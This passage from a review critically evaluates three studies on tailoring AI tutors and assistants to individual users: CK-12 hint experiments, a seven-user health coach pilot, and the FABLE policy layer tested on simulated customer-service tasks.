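They also tested whether the effect of help, compared with no help, varied between students. One test checks whether students with a larger predicted benefit gain more than average. Another ranks students by predicted benefit and checks whether those at the top gain most. For second attempts, the tests detected variation for 2.1% and 0.8% of the forms of help, respectively. With so many tests, hundreds would pass at the 5% level by chance, so the researchers used a correction that aims to keep false findings to at most a fifth of those reported.

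Simpler tests found more variation in one outcome, the final ability estimate. For about 10% of the forms of help, the effect on this estimate depended on how far into the session the student was, probably because help given late in a session can influence fewer answers. Such variation changes the size of the benefit but is not a reason to choose a different form of help.

The study is strong evidence against large gains from tailoring on individual questions, but it could have missed small ones. Suppose 900 students received each of two forms of help, as on the membrane question, and a tailored rule would switch half of all students from one to the other. The standard error of its estimated gain in correct second attempts would be about 1.6 percentage points, so a gain of two points would usually go undetected. Across thousands of questions, such gains could add up to a useful improvement.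 The researchers counted the forms of help with a significant gain but did not pool the gains across questions. They suggest studying groups of similar forms of help in future work.

Most of the questions also test recall of facts, and one clear paragraph may suit nearly everyone for those. Students may differ more in how they respond to help with deeper problems. But Schmucker and colleagues cite a study by Nie and colleagues in which a mathematics tutor chose among four ways of responding to questions from 270 people. There too, a policy that used test scores and anxiety about mathematics had about the same estimated results as one that ignored them.

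For an assistant, this suggests first looking for the best behaviour for each type of request. In the CK-12 courses, this approach produced most of the gain without using any information about the user, and a live experiment confirmed the result. Schmucker and colleagues also conclude that better hints and explanations would improve the system more than a more complicated rule for choosing among the existing ones.

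### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae evaluated four policies for their health coach using the log of its conversations with seven students. Two were uniform policies, one that never used a tool and one that always did. A third used a tool when simple triggers appeared in the conversation, and the fourth adjusted these triggers to the user's health literacy. The objective score in the table is a measure of tool success plus a measure of engagement, which reflects things like delay and clarity.

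| Policy | Objective score | Satisfaction | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple triggers | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Triggers adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

The tailored policy did worse on the combined score than always using a tool, though the intervals overlap. This is little evidence about learned rules, because Ozolcer and Bae wrote the tailored policy by hand. The policy also did not use users' confidence in their own abilities, so it could not single out users with low literacy and high confidence, the subgroup that tools appeared to harm.

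Never using a tool ranks best on both the objective score and satisfaction, but always using one ranks best on the combined score. The weights probably explain this. A successful tool call earns +1, a failed one −1, and a reply without a tool 0. About four in five calls succeeded, so a call earned roughly 0.6 on average. The objective score weights tool success and engagement equally, but for users with high literacy the combined score gives tool success a weight of 0.5 and engagement only 0.2. The ranking therefore depends on how much the operator values a successful tool call for its own sake. Users rated replies without tools higher, at 4.38 stars against 4.02, but these are raw averages, and the requests answered without tools may have been easier.

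The satisfaction estimates are also hard to believe. If Ozolcer and Bae standardized the ratings in the usual way, the logged ratings average zero, but all four policies score about −0.6. Users left a fifth of the replies unrated, and those replies would have had to be about three standard deviations worse than the rated ones to bring the overall average down to −0.6.

Errors in the propensities may be part of the problem. The system did not store them, so the researchers estimated them afterwards with a classifier. Its predicted probabilities for the choice of tool differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true propensity is 0.2 and the classifier estimates 0.36, a reply gets a weight of 2.8 instead of 5. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that this can bias the results, and use a doubly robust estimator for satisfaction to reduce the risk.

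The subgroup results are weaker still. Always using tools, rather than never using them, lowered the estimated satisfaction of users with low literacy and high confidence by 1.436 standard deviations, or more than one star. But the seven users fall into four subgroups, so at least one subgroup has only one person. The researchers give no intervals for these differences, and one person's mood or choice of topics could produce a large difference.

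The subgroup figures also don't fit the overall ones. Always using tools changed the objective score by about +0.58, +0.60, +0.17 and −0.32 in the four subgroups, but by −0.10 overall. An ordinary average could be that low only if the last subgroup, which tools appeared to harm, supplied at least 55% of the replies. In that case, its 1.436 drop in satisfaction would have lowered overall satisfaction by at least 0.55, but the table shows a fall of only 0.03. Self-normalized weights can cause this mismatch by giving the same subgroup a different share of each policy's average.

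Ozolcer and Bae also ran a simulation with four hidden types of user. A personalized policy completed the user's goal in 93.5% of episodes, compared with 51.5% for simple triggers. But it identified the user's type correctly only 5% of the time, while random guessing among four equally common types would be right 25% of the time. The improvement probably didn't come from knowing the user's type.

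The pilot supports the researchers' advice to report results for each subgroup, since an average can hide harm. An operator cannot use the pilot to decide which users should get tools.

### Learning online with simulated customers

*Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FABLE, a system that learns during use and leaves the language model unchanged. For each task, FABLE chooses one of 18 combinations of settings, which control how much of the conversation the agent draws on, whether it checks information or asks for missing details, and how it words its answer. FABLE then receives a single score for the whole combination.

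FABLE uses that score to update its estimates for every combination that shares a setting with the one just used. If a user dislikes clarifying questions, for example, FABLE becomes less likely to ask them, whatever the style of answer. It explores by Thompson sampling: it randomly draws one set of preferences that fits the evidence so far and acts as if that set were true. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike, so FABLE explores less.

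Jin and colleagues tested FABLE on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated customers. Each customer had one of two profiles, preferring either concise answers or more explanation. In each of four areas, such as airlines and banking, FABLE learned from 20 tasks, then the researchers froze it and tested it on 20 others.

| Policy | Reward | Style match | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
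| Agent without a policy layer | 0.563 | 0.435 | 60.8% |
| One learned policy for both profiles | 0.552 | 0.481 | 58.8% |
| A separate learned policy for each profile | 0.580 | 0.579 | 59.2% |
| FABLE without learning from feedback | 0.635 | 0.693 | 62.5% |
| FABLE | 0.640 | 0.717 | 62.5% |

Compared with the agent alone, FABLE raised the reward by 0.077 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.127) and the style match by 0.281 (0.210 to 0.354). The share of tasks completed rose by 1.7 percentage points (−4.6 to 7.9). Jin and colleagues do not claim an improvement in task success, and the interval includes declines larger than the two points they had set as acceptable.

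Nearly all of the gain in reward comes from style. Style match has a weight of 0.25 in the reward, so its gain of 0.281 contributes about 0.070 of the total gain of 0.077. A fixed formula scores style match from the length of the answer and the assigned profile. The result therefore shows that FABLE can produce answers of the requested length, but real customers might not be any happier with them.

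The main tables don't include the best fixed combination of settings for everyone. The closest substitute is the comparison between one learned policy for both profiles and a separate one for each, both without initial information about preferences. Separate policies improved the style match by 0.098 and the reward by 0.028, but hardly changed the share of tasks completed. Tailoring should help with style here, because the two profiles were designed to have opposite tastes. The CK-12 results suggest that such large differences may be less common among real users than designers expect.

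FABLE did better than the separate policies mainly because it started with each customer's profile. Removing the profile lowered its style match by 0.163 (0.128 to 0.199), while removing learning from feedback lowered it by only 0.024 (0.003 to 0.045). When users can say what they prefer, an operator may therefore learn more by asking them than from 20 rounds of ratings.
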